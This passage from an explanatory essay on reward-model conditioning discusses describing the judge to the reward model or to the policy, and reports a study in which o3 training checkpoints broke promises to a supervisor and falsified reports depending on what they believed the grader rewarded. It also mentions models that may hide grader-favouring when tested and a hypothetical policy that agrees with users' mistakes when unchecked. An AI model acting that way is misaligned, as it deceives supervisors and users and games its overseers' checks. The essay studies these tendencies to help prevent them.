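The developer can fill in facts about the user by estimating who sends such prompts. Facts about the judge are harder to fill in, because describing the typical annotator would reproduce the faults of the original labels, including those caused by three-minute deadlines and missing expertise. The obvious alternative is to ask for the judgement of an expert with unlimited time.

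No annotator had unlimited time, and the data may not include experts who had much time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that novices choose the correct answer 40% of the time after three minutes and 60% after thirty. Experts have only ever had three minutes, and they choose correctly 70% of the time. If the reward model is built so that extra time raises both groups' log-odds of choosing correctly by the same amount, it will predict 84% for experts with thirty minutes. The labels also fit a true figure of 72%, which could be right if experts see everything important at once, or 95%, which could be right if their remaining errors take a long check to catch.

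Unlimited time makes the problem worse. If every tenfold increase in time adds the same amount to the log-odds that an expert is right, the model will predict that an expert with unlimited time is always right. That prediction would come from the assumed curve, since nobody observed such an expert.

Harris and colleagues' success with an unusually strict evaluator is somewhat encouraging, but that evaluator's strictness depended on a single number, and some of their models never learned to use the descriptions. With human judges, a reward model might respond to the words "expert" and "unlimited time" by favouring long answers full of jargon, or it might ignore them, as some models did with the instruction to prefer poor responses.

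A developer can narrow the gap by paying some experts to spend thirty minutes or an hour on a sample of the same pairs. If a reward model trained on the shorter judgements predicts these experts' choices well, it is safer to extrapolate a little further. If it doesn't, the longer judgements are valuable training data. The experts still won't have unlimited time, but "expert with one hour" would describe people who actually judged the pairs.

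More expertise also doesn't settle every question, as Coyne's separation of medical accuracy from tone implies. With conditioning, the developer has to choose whose judgement to use, whereas in ordinary training that depends on who happened to be in the rater pool.

### Telling the policy about its judge

So far the context has gone to the reward model. A developer could also give it to the policy, as Harris and colleagues did when they described the evaluator in the training prompt. This risks teaching the policy to please whoever is judging it.

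*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) measured this tendency in versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one reinforcement learning run, which was aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research, call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards.

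They changed those beliefs by fine-tuning copies of each version on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents. In one set of documents, OpenAI's automatic grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other set, the roles were reversed. Neither set showed a model acting on these goals. The contrast between grader and leadership matters because a model trained only on documents about the grader might reasonably infer that everyone wants what the grader rewards.

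The models then faced a programming task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but needed the tool to finish.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader wanted completion | Broke the promise when the grader wanted honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended almost entirely on what it believed the grader wanted. The same pattern appeared in a task that gave the models an incentive to falsify a report. In tests of neutral coding habits, such as choosing single or double quotation marks, the grader's influence also grew during training, while the relative influence of users and leadership changed comparatively little.

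This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more sensitive to its grader, but it comes from one training run and mostly short programming tasks. The versions tested had no safety training, so the percentages don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. The researchers also can't rule out that fine-tuning on the documents changed more than the intended beliefs.

The models had learned about the grader through fine-tuning, whereas conditioning would put the description in the prompt. Højmark and colleagues also tested prompts that stated which coding style the grader wanted and which style someone else wanted. Both the early and late versions of the model shifted towards the grader's choice, but they often ignored the statement unless the researchers also told them to reason about it. This test did not show the increase over training. A more capable model may recognize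 such a prompt as a test and hide its tendency to favor the grader. In one transcript, which the researchers picked as a striking example, the user asked for an odd number, metadata revealed that the grader rewarded even ones, and the model chose to satisfy the grader.

A hypothetical example shows why it matters which model receives the context. Suppose correcting a user's mistake always earns a reward of 1. Agreeing with the mistake earns 1.2 from a hurried judge, who doesn't notice the mistake, and 0.2 from a careful one. Hurried judges supply 90% of the labels.

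| Who receives the description of the judge | Reward for agreeing with the mistake | What the policy learns |
|---|---|---|
| Neither model | 1.1 on average | Agree |
| Both models | 1.2 or 0.2, depending on the judge | Agree when the judge is hurried |
| Reward model only, always set to "careful judge" | 0.2 | Correct the mistake |

When both models receive the description, the developer can get honest corrections by telling the policy that its judge is careful. But the policy has also learned when agreement raises its reward, and it may use that knowledge whenever a conversation suggests that nobody is checking. When only the reward model receives the description, the policy is trained toward the same lesson on every prompt, and its input contains no cue for behaving differently with different judges.

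Yu and colleagues' work suggests that this arrangement is practical. They trained a chatbot on 2,000 safety prompts with RewardAnything's scores as the only reward. RewardAnything was given one written principle about refusing harmful requests gently without refusing safe ones. After training, the chatbot wrongly refused slightly fewer safe requests, and more of its necessary refusals offered an alternative. The test used no human labels or description of a judge.

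Facts about the user are different, because the policy needs them to choose the right answer. If the prompt says that the child is two, both the policy and the reward model should receive that fact. If only the reward model receives it, the reward will depend on how well the answer fits an age the policy wasn't given. With the earlier numbers, the policy would do best on average by asking for the child's weight, which is useful when the information is missing but annoying when the user has already given it.

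It is therefore sensible to give facts about the user to both models and facts about the judge only to the reward model. The drawback is that inoculation prompting, which keeps an unwanted behaviour tied to a stated instruction, works only if the policy can read the instruction. A developer who can't correct a fault in the reward might still prefer to describe it to the policy and accept some risk that the policy learns to please the grader.

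A policy can also form its own idea of the judge without being given the description. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, the o3 versions reasoned explicitly about graders in about 30% of transcripts. If the reward model mispredicts what a careful judge would prefer, the policy can learn to exploit that error without any information about judges. A developer could check for grader-pleasing by training one policy with descriptions of the judge and one without, then applying Højmark and colleagues' test to both.
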